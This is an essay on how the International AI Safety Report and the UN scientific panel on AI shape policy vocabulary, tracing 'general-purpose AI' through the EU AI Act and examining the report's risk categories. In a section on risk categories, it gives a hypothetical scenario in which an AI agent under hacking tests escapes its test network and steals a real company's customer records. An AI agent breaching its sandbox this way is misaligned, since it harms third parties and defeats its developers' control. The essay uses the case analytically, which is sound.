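# How international AI assessments shape the vocabulary of AI policy

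## What the assessments are and how a report can change the language of policy

In international science policy, an assessment is a report in which a mandated group of experts reviews existing research for governments without recommending policy. Environmental policy has had such reports for decades, and some of their concepts lasted longer than the decisions they informed. Artificial intelligence now has two assessments. The International AI Safety Report ("the Safety Report") first appeared as an interim version in May 2024, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body ("the UN panel"), published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

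Assessments contain a vocabulary as well as findings. The Safety Report covers "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and is meant to help governments with an "evidence dilemma", its term for the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. Some of this language also appears in laws and government papers, but it is much less clear where those texts got it, or whether the words will still be in use once today's decisions have lapsed.

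### Who writes the Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The United Kingdom, the host, commissioned the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. According to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

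Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure at the front of the second edition. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop systems that the report reviews. The published list of nominators includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States.

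The writers, led by Bengio, decide what to do with all these comments. They "jointly had full discretion" over the content, so no government has to approve a sentence before it appears. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for preparing and approving reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. Governments have not agreed to the Safety Report's terms in this way, so a ministry's later use of one is its own choice and needs explaining.

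The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which are those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, because they expected other assessments, including the UN panel's, to deal with these broader concerns.

### Who writes for the UN panel

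The legal basis of the UN panel is resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, serving in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The Secretary-General proposes a list of members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, the Inquirer reported, and the Trump administration objected to what it called "the nontransparent way" of choosing among them. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

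The panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other parties, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

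The resolution contains few rules on review. Members commit themselves to drafting and reviewing, and they may consult outside experts informally, but the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the remaining rules themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this gap to governments' failure to agree on anything fuller. A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. This matters for vocabulary as well as findings, because an official who borrows a term from a scientific body is partly relying on that body's standing. In a review at its eighty-second session, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel, whose terms could easily stay in use after it ends.

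### What is left when a report may not recommend

Neither group may tell governments what to do. Principle 11 of the UK government's procedures for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* requires reports to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

So the writers cannot advise a minister to license the largest models, but they still have to name those models, decide which harms to group together, and describe why the models are hard to govern. Any review of research requires such choices, even one that must be neutral.

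Assessments can also influence policy through their findings, but findings about AI go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A policy paper that quoted the earlier figure needed correcting within a year, while one that had adopted the three-way sorting of risks did not.

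There is also good reason to doubt that any definition can be neutral. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that covers 101 definitions of 69 terms, describes a broad and a narrow effect of terminology. The broad effect is on perception, because any term for AI emphasizes one feature of the technology over others. Research cited in the review found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical function, while policymakers tend to define it by its similarity to human performance, which may tilt policy towards future threats. The narrow effect is legal, because a definition in a statute determines whom the statute covers. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Hardware improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six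 times in a decade.

The second edition contains a small example of a description being read as a list of things one might do. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword that the report highlights "practical approaches", among them dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments. The writers described these practices under the names that people in the field use, but recommended none of them.

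### Weiss on how officials use research

The idea that research reaches policy mostly through concepts owes much to Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied officials' use of social science in the 1970s. In her 1977 paper on the "enlightenment function" of research, Weiss argued that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway quotes this line in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* as a corrective to her own field of education. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) set out seven ways of thinking about research use, which later writers commonly reduce to three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

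The best illustrations come from Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), which reports her team's interviews with 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies.

Instrumental use means that a finding directly affects a decision. One federal official said that the agency had shifted its emphasis from in-patient to out-patient care because data showed most alcoholics could do well in out-patient services. In conceptual use, research changes how someone understands a problem, whether or not a decision follows. A psychiatrist recalled that an article on diagnosis and labelling had made him aware that a label is sometimes bad for the patient. Symbolic use means citing research as justification or decoration. Another official said that the one time he gave "a damn about references" was when he prepared testimony for Congress.

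Weiss had asked whether the officials consciously used social science research on the job:

| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No, never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but described no way of using it | 10% |
| Yes, with general uses | 50% |
| Yes, with specific uses | 7% |

Someone looking only for instrumental use would find the 7%, which explains the old complaint that government ignores research. Weiss thought the complaint mistaken. She described a process she called "knowledge creep", in which officials read research to keep up with their field and merge it with what they learn from colleagues, newspapers and their own experience. They soon forget where each idea came from. When they later draft a budget line, a guideline or a piece of advice, what they have absorbed affects which conditions they treat as fixed and which they think they can change. The other half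 of her title, "decision accretion", refers to policy that builds up from many such small steps in many offices, often without any moment of decision that research could have tipped.

The evidence for this is self-reported and comes from one sector in one country almost fifty years ago. Weiss at first found the answers suspiciously positive, but their detail persuaded her. A sceptic could still reply that an influence people cannot identify is very hard to distinguish from no influence, and that 7% is the only solid number in the table. On this view, knowledge creep explains why evidence is missing, so missing evidence can never count against it. That seems a fair objection to knowledge creep as a general theory. It has less force for an assessment, which has a publication date, a fixed text and, in the Safety Report's case, a glossary. One can compare an assessment's wording with a policy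 text in a way that Weiss could not compare an official's outlook with everything the official had ever read.

Here, "instrumental influence" means a traceable effect of an assessment on one particular decision. "Conceptual influence" means a change in the terms, categories or problems with which policymakers think, whether or not a decision follows. Conceptual and symbolic use are harder to separate than the labels suggest. Weiss noticed that officials who adopt the language of research merely to win an argument may find their positions "subtly influenced by the structure of its rules". Davies and Nutley (2015), in a primer for the William T. Grant Foundation, still argued 35 years later that scholars of research use paid too much attention to the single decision-maker with a single question, and too little to slower conceptual influence.

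### What a frame is

Some terms imply a whole way of stating a problem, usually called a frame. The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defined framing in *Framing* (1993) by selection and salience. A writer selects certain parts of a situation and makes them easier to notice and remember, which favours a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news. Stories that used it presented certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them, and commended US support for the other side.

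A frame need not have all four parts. An assessment that recommends nothing officially lacks the remedy, but it can still define the problem and name the cause, which narrows the choice of remedies. For example, if a report lists a harm under malicious use rather than malfunctions, the obvious responses concern the people who misuse AI rather than how the AI is engineered.

Entman illustrated the strength of the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when told that 400 people would die under it. Government departments deliberate for longer than experimental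 subjects, so the effect should not be the same size for them, though it might work in the same direction.

In Entman's account, frames work by omission as much as by emphasis. The second edition has a narrower scope, so a reader who treats its table of contents as a list of AI risks will not find copyright or bias there. Entman also cited the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame is most powerful once a single term encodes it. When everyone uses the term, a speaker who avoids it risks sounding uninformed. This is a plausible reason why a concept might last even if the people using it don't remember the report or agree with it.

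Entman added a warning, however. A researcher who finds a frame in a text has not shown that it influenced any reader.

### Four tests for a borrowed term

When a term from an assessment appears in a policy text, four tests help to decide whether it came from the assessment.

1. The term appears in the government's texts only after the assessment came out.
2. The definition in the policy text matches the one in the assessment.
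3. The policy text cites the assessment, ideally at the term itself.
4. The wording is distinctive enough to rule out a common source.

The timing test can rule out a borrowing but cannot prove one. It can also reveal language that passed from governments to the assessments. Governments at Bletchley Park declared in November 2023 that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, before any edition of the Safety Report existed, and Bengio and colleagues quote that declaration to explain their own scope. A matching definition is stronger evidence because it has more parts that can differ. Weiss's interviews give reason to be cautious about citations, even though they look like the best evidence of all. When her team asked officials to name a useful study, 72% did, and some of them "arbitrarily pulled a title out of their heads or off the bookshelf". Distinctiveness is the hardest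 test to apply because earlier uses of a term could be anywhere.

Here is an invented sentence from an invented ministry's strategy paper, dated April 2026:

> Because general-purpose AI poses an evidence dilemma, the ministry will review its rules every year.

Assume that neither term occurs in the ministry's papers from before 2024. Both then pass on timing.

The strategy's glossary defines "evidence dilemma" as the danger of fixing bad rules in place by acting early and of leaving the public exposed by acting late. This matches the description by Bengio and colleagues. For "general-purpose AI," however, the glossary copies the legal definition in the EU's AI Act, which is narrower than theirs.

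The ministry cites the Safety Report once, for the number of people who use AI systems every week. The citation shows that somebody in the ministry consulted the report, but not where either term came from.

The remaining test is whether the term is distinctive. "General-purpose AI" fails, because the ministry could easily have taken it from the AI Act. The worry behind "evidence dilemma" is older than AI policy and closely related to what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody fully understands a technology's impacts while it is still new. But the name "evidence dilemma" is far less common than the worry. A reasonable conclusion is that the ministry probably took that name from the Safety Report or from someone who had read it, and that its use of "general-purpose AI" is not evidence that it drew on the report.

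The sentence commits the ministry only to the annual review, which none of the tests covers. The ministry may have planned the review long before and added the opening clause in the last draft. In that case the term changed nothing, and its use was symbolic, but a word count could not distinguish it from conceptual influence. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the questions in a public consultation, or the way the ministry divides work among its offices.

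The tests can also miss a real borrowing when the idea is given another name. In its press release on the UN panel's preliminary report, the United Nations described an "evidence challenge": policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. In an explainer on the same report, UN News (2026) wrote of an "evidence dilemma". A search for "evidence dilemma" would find the explainer but miss the press release, though both describe nearly the same idea.

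Two texts may also share a word because they share an author. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so similar language in both is weak evidence that a second, independent group of experts found the concept useful. The United Nations and the OECD nominate members of the Safety Report's advisory panel, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides much of the report's secretariat. Officials who worked on the drafts may well write policy papers afterwards. A matching phrase in a British or UN document therefore needs more support from the other tests than the same phrase in a paper from a government that was not involved in the report.

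## The term "general-purpose AI"

"General-purpose AI", the Safety Report's name for its subject, had already been in drafts of the EU's AI Act for two and a half years when the report's interim version came out in May 2024. Officials had introduced the term to close a gap in product law, and at first it referred to AI that the Act would not cover.

### From an exemption to a regulated category

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a form of product-safety law. A provider's duties depend on its "intended purpose" for an AI system. Software for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk, for example, while a spam filter does not. This approach suits finished products but works badly for a company that sells image-recognition software to other businesses, since the seller may not know whether a buyer will use it to sort parcels or identify suspects.

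National governments took up the problem in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate legislation. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted a new title on general purpose AI. It did so because, according to the Council's *Progress report* (2021), someone may build such a system into another one, and the original provider may then have little or no influence over compliance.

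In the Slovenian text, the Council of the EU described these systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. Under the text, they had no intended purpose, so selling one did not trigger the Act's duties. A company that put its own name on the system, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on those duties.

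The drafters most likely formed "general purpose" from "intended purpose". Using the two terms together caused confusion because the Commission had defined an intended purpose as whatever use the provider intends, however broad. Under that definition, a system made for general use has an intended purpose, so the Slovenian text had to rule out that reading expressly.

France held the presidency in May 2022 and reversed the policy. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) kept much the same list of functions but required providers to meet rules on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and accuracy if anyone might use their system for a high-risk task. For these systems, one clause replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use". The draft exempted small and medium-sized firms. A larger provider could avoid the rules by excluding every high-risk use in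 its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

So within six months the governments had replaced an exemption with a set of duties, but had hardly changed the term "general-purpose AI". This happened before any assessment used the term.

Business groups attacked the duties. *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, from the software lobby BSA and other trade associations, called the French text a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", since the Act had tied risk to particular uses. The governments nevertheless adopted a common position unanimously. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) gives the date as 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released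 ChatGPT.

### "Foundation model" and the compromise of 2023

The rival term, "foundation model", came from Stanford, where Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* in August 2021. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally using "self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns from data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.

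"General-purpose" describes how many uses a system has, while "foundation" describes its place in a supply chain, where other people build on the model and a flaw in it can turn up in everything they build. The difference matters in borderline cases. An ordinary speech recogniser was general-purpose under the Council's 2022 definition because a hospital, a bank and a car maker could all install it, but it does not fit the Stanford definition of a foundation model because its developers trained it for one task.

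The European Parliament preferred the Stanford term, "foundation model". Its June 2023 position defined such a model by broad training data, a design aimed at "generality of output", and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Parliament set requirements for the model itself, including risk assessment, data governance, energy efficiency and registration, which applied before anyone had built a product on it.

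The Parliament also wrote its own definition of a general purpose AI system, which seems to draw partly on academic work. In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) objected that the Council's drafts covered clearly single-purpose software. They found few earlier uses of the term, and its meaning varied widely among them. Some scholars used it for machines that match or exceed human abilities, while others applied it to a medical simulation that could handle any disease.

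Gutierrez and colleagues argued that part of the problem is that a system can be general in at least four respects: its abilities, the economic domains it serves, the tasks it performs and the outputs it produces. An image classifier is general by domain, because many industries can use it, but narrow by task. Generality also does not imply competence, since a system can be mediocre at many things. Under their task-based definition, a system is general-purpose if it can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which it was not "intentionally and specifically ...". A voice assistant assembled from separate single-task programs would not qualify.

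Eight months later the Parliament's definition covered systems usable in applications for which they were not "intentionally and specifically designed". The timing, the similarity between the two definitions and the unusual pair of adverbs are consistent with borrowing. The Parliament's text cites no source, as is normal for a statute. Three of the paper's five authors listed an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made recommendations on the same articles of the Act. If the Parliament did borrow the phrase, it may well have come through lobbying, though both texts could also have drawn on an earlier draft.

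By the autumn of 2023, the negotiators had one term for systems and another for models. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 28 November, said the two approaches focused on different parts of the value chain but were apparently motivated by the same concerns. It proposed merging them under the heading "general-purpose AI models", which it called "technology-neutral". The new term combined the Council's "general-purpose" with the Parliament's "models".

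Article 3(63) of the final regulation (European Union, 2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The article mentions training "using self-supervision at scale", which is Stanford's phrase, and the wide range of tasks comes from the Parliament's definition of a foundation model. The regulation therefore uses the governments' term, but much of its definition comes from definitions of the rival term, "foundation model". Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else.

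### Why the Safety Report used the term

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave three reasons for concentrating on general-purpose AI: it had progressed fastest, researchers had studied its risks less than those of narrow AI, and the writers had little time. The report also called it "a much weaker concept" than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. None of this explains the choice of name. "Foundation model" would have excluded narrow AI and AGI equally well, and Bommasani himself was in the writing group.

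Scientists most likely took the term from the governments that commissioned the report. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, those governments described the frontier of AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that could "perform a wide variety of tasks". The interim report later used the same phrase to define general-purpose AI.

The AI Act may also have contributed to the choice of term. Juha Heikkilä, from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, was on the Expert Advisory Panel, and Bengio acknowledged that the panel's comments had helped shape the report's scope. The European Parliament had voted for the Act in March 2024, two months before the report was published. It would have been odd to give policymakers a different term for a category that Europe was about to regulate, although the people involved may not have reasoned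 that way.

The 2024 edition gave the "limited timeframe" as one reason for excluding narrow AI. The 2025 edition kept the focus on general-purpose AI but justified it by rapid progress and wide commercial use instead. The 2026 edition kept the same focus.

### Five definitions and two systems

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines the term and makes general-purpose systems its main topic. The five texts differ more in use than a side-by-side reading suggests.

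| Text | What counts as general-purpose | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act, 2024 | A model with "significant generality" that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks | Others can integrate it into various downstream systems; research models not yet on the market fall outside |
| Bengio, interim report, 2024 | A model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that people can adapt to do so | Variety within a single domain is enough |
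| Safety Report, 2025 edition | AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks | None in the summary definition |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Models and systems capable of a wide variety of tasks | "Across different contexts" |
| United Nations, UN panel, 2026 | AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or adapt to do so | Grouped with foundation models and contrasted with task-specific AI |

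GPT-4, the model that powered ChatGPT when the interim report appeared, meets all five. It translates, summarises, writes programs and answers questions, and thousands of companies have built products on it.

AlphaFold is harder to classify. Google DeepMind developed it to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. According to the United Nations, more than three million researchers use its predictions. It is a foundation in the everyday sense, since much other work depends on it. But predicting structures is one kind of task, so AlphaFold probably doesn't qualify as general-purpose under the AI Act. The UN panel mentions it as a scientific application without classifying it, but the panel contrasts general-purpose AI with task-specific AI, which suggests the same answer.

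The definitions differ on whether a broader biological model is general-purpose AI. Suppose a company releases one that predicts protein structures, designs new proteins and estimates the effects of mutations. It counts under the interim report, because Bengio included AI that performs many tasks within a domain "like structural biology". The 2026 edition's phrase "across different contexts" leaves unclear whether it counts. In the EU, the criterion in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 is more than 10^23 computing operations in training and an ability to generate language, images or video. A model that produces only protein data would not meet that criterion, though it is only indicative. A policymaker worried about the misuse of biology could therefore find the model covered as general-purpose AI in the Safety Report but outside the EU's duties for general-purpose AI.

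The two definitions also classify specialised products differently. If a law firm's supplier adapts GPT-4 so that it only checks contracts, the result is still a general-purpose system under the interim report's definition, which included systems built on a specialised model derived from a general one. It is not one under Article 3(66), because it no longer serves a variety of purposes. The interim report classified products by the technology they were built on, but what a product can do matters more to a regulator.

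### Use outside the EU

Elsewhere the term is easier to find in policy papers than in binding law. The British government used "highly capable general-purpose AI" in a consultation response in February 2024, three months before the interim report. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that defines general-purpose AI systems, but its risk tiers resemble those in the AI Act, so the Act is a more likely source than the interim report.

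In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for "dual-use foundation models". California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, also builds on the term "foundation model". It defines this as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition is almost word for word the European Parliament's from June 2023, though the EU dropped the term during its own negotiations, before California passed its law.

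The terms a minister uses in a report's foreword may reveal little about the terms in that country's laws. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, introduced the interim report in 2024 as a study of the capabilities and risks of "general purpose AI", but the basic law on AI that the country's parliament passed that December attaches its main duties to "high-impact" and "generative" AI. China's 2023 rules likewise apply to "generative AI services". India's minister used "general-purpose AI systems" in the foreword to the 2026 edition, but people introducing a report tend to use its vocabulary.

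*Concepts in advanced AI governance* comes closest to a count of how often each term occurs in the world's AI laws. It lists 69 terms and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. However, it counts definitions in the literature, so a term that one scholar coined adds as much to the total as a term in a law that binds every AI company in Europe. The total therefore doesn't show which terms are most common in law.

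Counting words in statutes would have its own problems. The Bletchley Declaration uses "general-purpose AI models" and "foundation models" in one sentence, so a count would include both. The Council's negotiators used the abbreviation "GPAI" for general-purpose AI in 2023, but since 2020 it had also stood for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that later merged with the OECD's work on AI. A search for "GPAI" would therefore return both meanings. Some academics avoid this problem by adding an S for "systems", as in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (2023).

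The four tests for a borrowed term therefore give different results for different texts. The AI Act fails on timing because its drafters had the term in 2021, and the British paper also fails on timing. Later national uses fail on distinctiveness, as the invented ministry's did. Economics is another possible source besides the AI Act, since economists have long called electricity and the steam engine "general-purpose technologies". The UN panel applies that phrase to AI on the same page as its definition of general-purpose AI, but the phrase refers to effects across an economy, not to how many tasks one model can do.

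The UN panel is the strongest case of the Safety Report's influence. In 2024 Bengio wrote of a model that "can perform, or can be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks". The panel's phrase is the "ability to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks". The panel cites no source at that point, but such a close match is unlikely to be chance, and the people the two assessments share readily explain it. Besides Bengio, at least four of the panel's 40 members had worked on or advised an edition of the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf.

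### Is the term too vague?

Almost any program can do more than one thing, and none of the five definitions gives the number of tasks a system must perform to count as general-purpose. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, 2023) presents four approaches to making the EU's definition workable. The obvious one is to count tasks, but this requires an agreed list of tasks, a minimum number and a standard of performance for each. Without an agreed list, "translate into French" and "translate into German" might count as one task or two.

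The EU uses proxies for generality. A recital in the final Act treats a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, as sufficiently general if its developers trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision. The Commission's later guidelines use training compute. Both measures are easy to check but can go out of date, as the American thresholds for high-performance computers did in the 1990s. Better data and design already allow some small models to outperform much larger ones.

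Vagueness does less harm in an assessment than in a statute. An assessment only has to indicate roughly which technology it covers, and no one is fined over a doubtful case. That vagueness may even be why the term passes so easily from one report to another. In a statute, it would leave companies unsure whether they had to comply. The AI Act's definition is longer and more awkward than the Safety Report's because it has to settle doubtful cases.

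The other common complaint is that the adjective hides purposes and the people who choose them. It describes breadth as a property of the technology, although someone decides to sell a chatbot to hospitals and someone else decides to ask it about chest pain. The Slovenian draft gave this complaint practical weight by inferring from the absence of a purpose that there was no duty. A label for the technology also cannot distinguish between uses with different risks. In a United Nations example from healthcare, the same kind of system can cut the time doctors spend on paperwork and also answer patients who are trying to diagnose themselves, where a mistake is far more dangerous.

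Defenders of the term can reply that it describes exactly this situation. Bengio observed that the uses of general-purpose AI are "often not predefined and only lightly restricted", which makes its risks hard to assess. If nobody can list the uses in advance, a regulator who waits for a specific purpose will act only after the model is already in many products. The company that trained the model may also be the only one that knows what went into it. This seems to me a sound argument for placing some duties on developers, though it would not justify ignoring the hospital.

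The term "general-purpose AI" excludes narrow AI, which Bengio acknowledged can also cause biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. The UN panel describes both kinds of AI and says the distinction matters, but it too concentrates on general-purpose systems. A ministry that took its list of concerns from either assessment would need another source on the risks of narrow systems, such as the software that already screens its citizens' job applications.

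### The duties attached to the term

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

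The Commission could not fine providers for breaking these rules during the first year. Under the Act's timetable, it gained that power on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces the rules. In 2023, the Council of the EU predicted that the office would be the first body in the world able to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models.

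Responsibility for supervising the products built on those models has been less settled. In April 2026, during talks on a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) listed this among five points on which its presidency wanted room to negotiate. The dispute concerned cases in which one company develops both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Either the AI Office or a national authority could plausibly be responsible, depending on whether one starts from the model or the product. The Parliament's term and the Council's had earlier differed along the same line.

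The omnibus also changed the order in which the Act takes effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties were the core of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not contain the term "general-purpose AI". The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models, but the main obligations for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, do not yet apply.

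## Sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about, whereas the AI Act's product rules depend on what a system is for. All three editions of the report use the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although the topics under them have changed a good deal.

### The sorting rule

Bengio and colleagues define each category in a sentence. In malicious use, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In a malfunction, an AI system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks result from the wide deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable models.)

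One can turn these definitions into questions to ask in order:

1. Did a person intend the harm? If so, it is malicious use.
2. If not, did an AI system fail to behave as its developer or user intended? If so, it is a malfunction.
3. If not, does the harm come from the wide adoption of AI? If so, it is a systemic risk.

The categories are a simplification. Bengio and colleagues call them "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", so a harm may belong to two of them or to none, though the report still has to place each topic somewhere in its table of contents.

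Voice-cloning fraud is malicious use because the criminal intends the harm. A criminal might copy a company director's voice from a recording, phone an employee and ask for an urgent transfer. Bengio and colleagues report that executives have sent millions to such callers, and that ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors who sounded like a relative. The software works as intended in these cases. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

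If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together, that counts as a malfunction because nobody intended the false answer. The 2025 edition uses false medical advice as an example of a reliability issue.

This second classification is shaky because behaviour counts as a failure only in comparison with some intended behaviour. General-purpose AI often has no specific intended purpose, as the drafters of the AI Act found. A developer could claim that its chatbot was never meant for medical questions, yet according to the United Nations, about one chatbot conversation in four reportedly concerns health or wellness. In the interim report, Bengio also counted as malfunctions the harms that follow when misleading advertising gives users a wrong idea of a product. In such cases the software may work as its engineers intended, and the fault lies in the marketing.

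The loss of entry-level jobs is a systemic risk. Suppose a publisher starts using AI to write product descriptions and stops hiring junior writers. It wants to save money, not to harm graduates, and the software works, so this is neither malicious use nor a malfunction. One publisher hardly affects the labour market, but thousands of employers making the same choice would.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The United Nations cites a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Danish data. The UN panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If that is right, wide adoption is only part of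 the cause. A government could then protect junior writers through employment policy without regulating AI.

### An AI agent that attacks the wrong company

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new AI agent can hack. Engineers build an imitation company network and instruct the agent to steal a file from it. They try to isolate the network from the internet but make a mistake, and the agent reaches the internet, breaks into a real company with a similar name and copies its customer records.

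The company's staff see a cyberattack, which the Safety Report covers under malicious use. But nobody meant to harm this company. The engineers wanted a break-in only into a network they owned. The agent's pursuit of a goal doesn't make this malicious use either, because the agent is not a person using AI.

Whether the agent's leaving the test network counts as a malfunction depends on its instructions. If the engineers told it to stay inside and it left anyway, it failed to behave as intended. If they set no limit because they trusted the network's isolation, the agent did what they asked and the isolation failed. Calling the second case a malfunction because the engineers would not have wanted the result would make almost any unwelcome result a malfunction, and the label would no longer help an investigator find what failed.

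The harm is not systemic either, because it involved one agent in one test. The careless isolation may still have had a wider cause, such as a competitor's plan to release a similar product soon, which left the engineers two days for work that needed two weeks. The definition of systemic risk does not cover that pressure, because it arose before anyone had adopted the agent.

The rule therefore gives either no answer or the answer "malfunction", which draws attention to the agent and away from the test. It would help more to ask who could have prevented the break-in, which in every version of the story is the developer. The United Nations similarly notes that agents can cause loss "without an identifiable human in the loop", and that rules on liability and incident reporting therefore need to account for operational control.

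### From "structure" to "systemic"

The distinction between intended and unintended harm predates the Safety Report. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach by 2019. They objected that this division draws attention only to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. Policy then concentrates on that step too, for instance by punishing culprits or issuing ethical guidelines for engineers.

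Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterexample was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a large war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

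They proposed adding a "structural perspective" that looks at how AI and its environment influence each other, including how AI can change incentives. For example, if a state uses AI to track a rival's missile submarines, the rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

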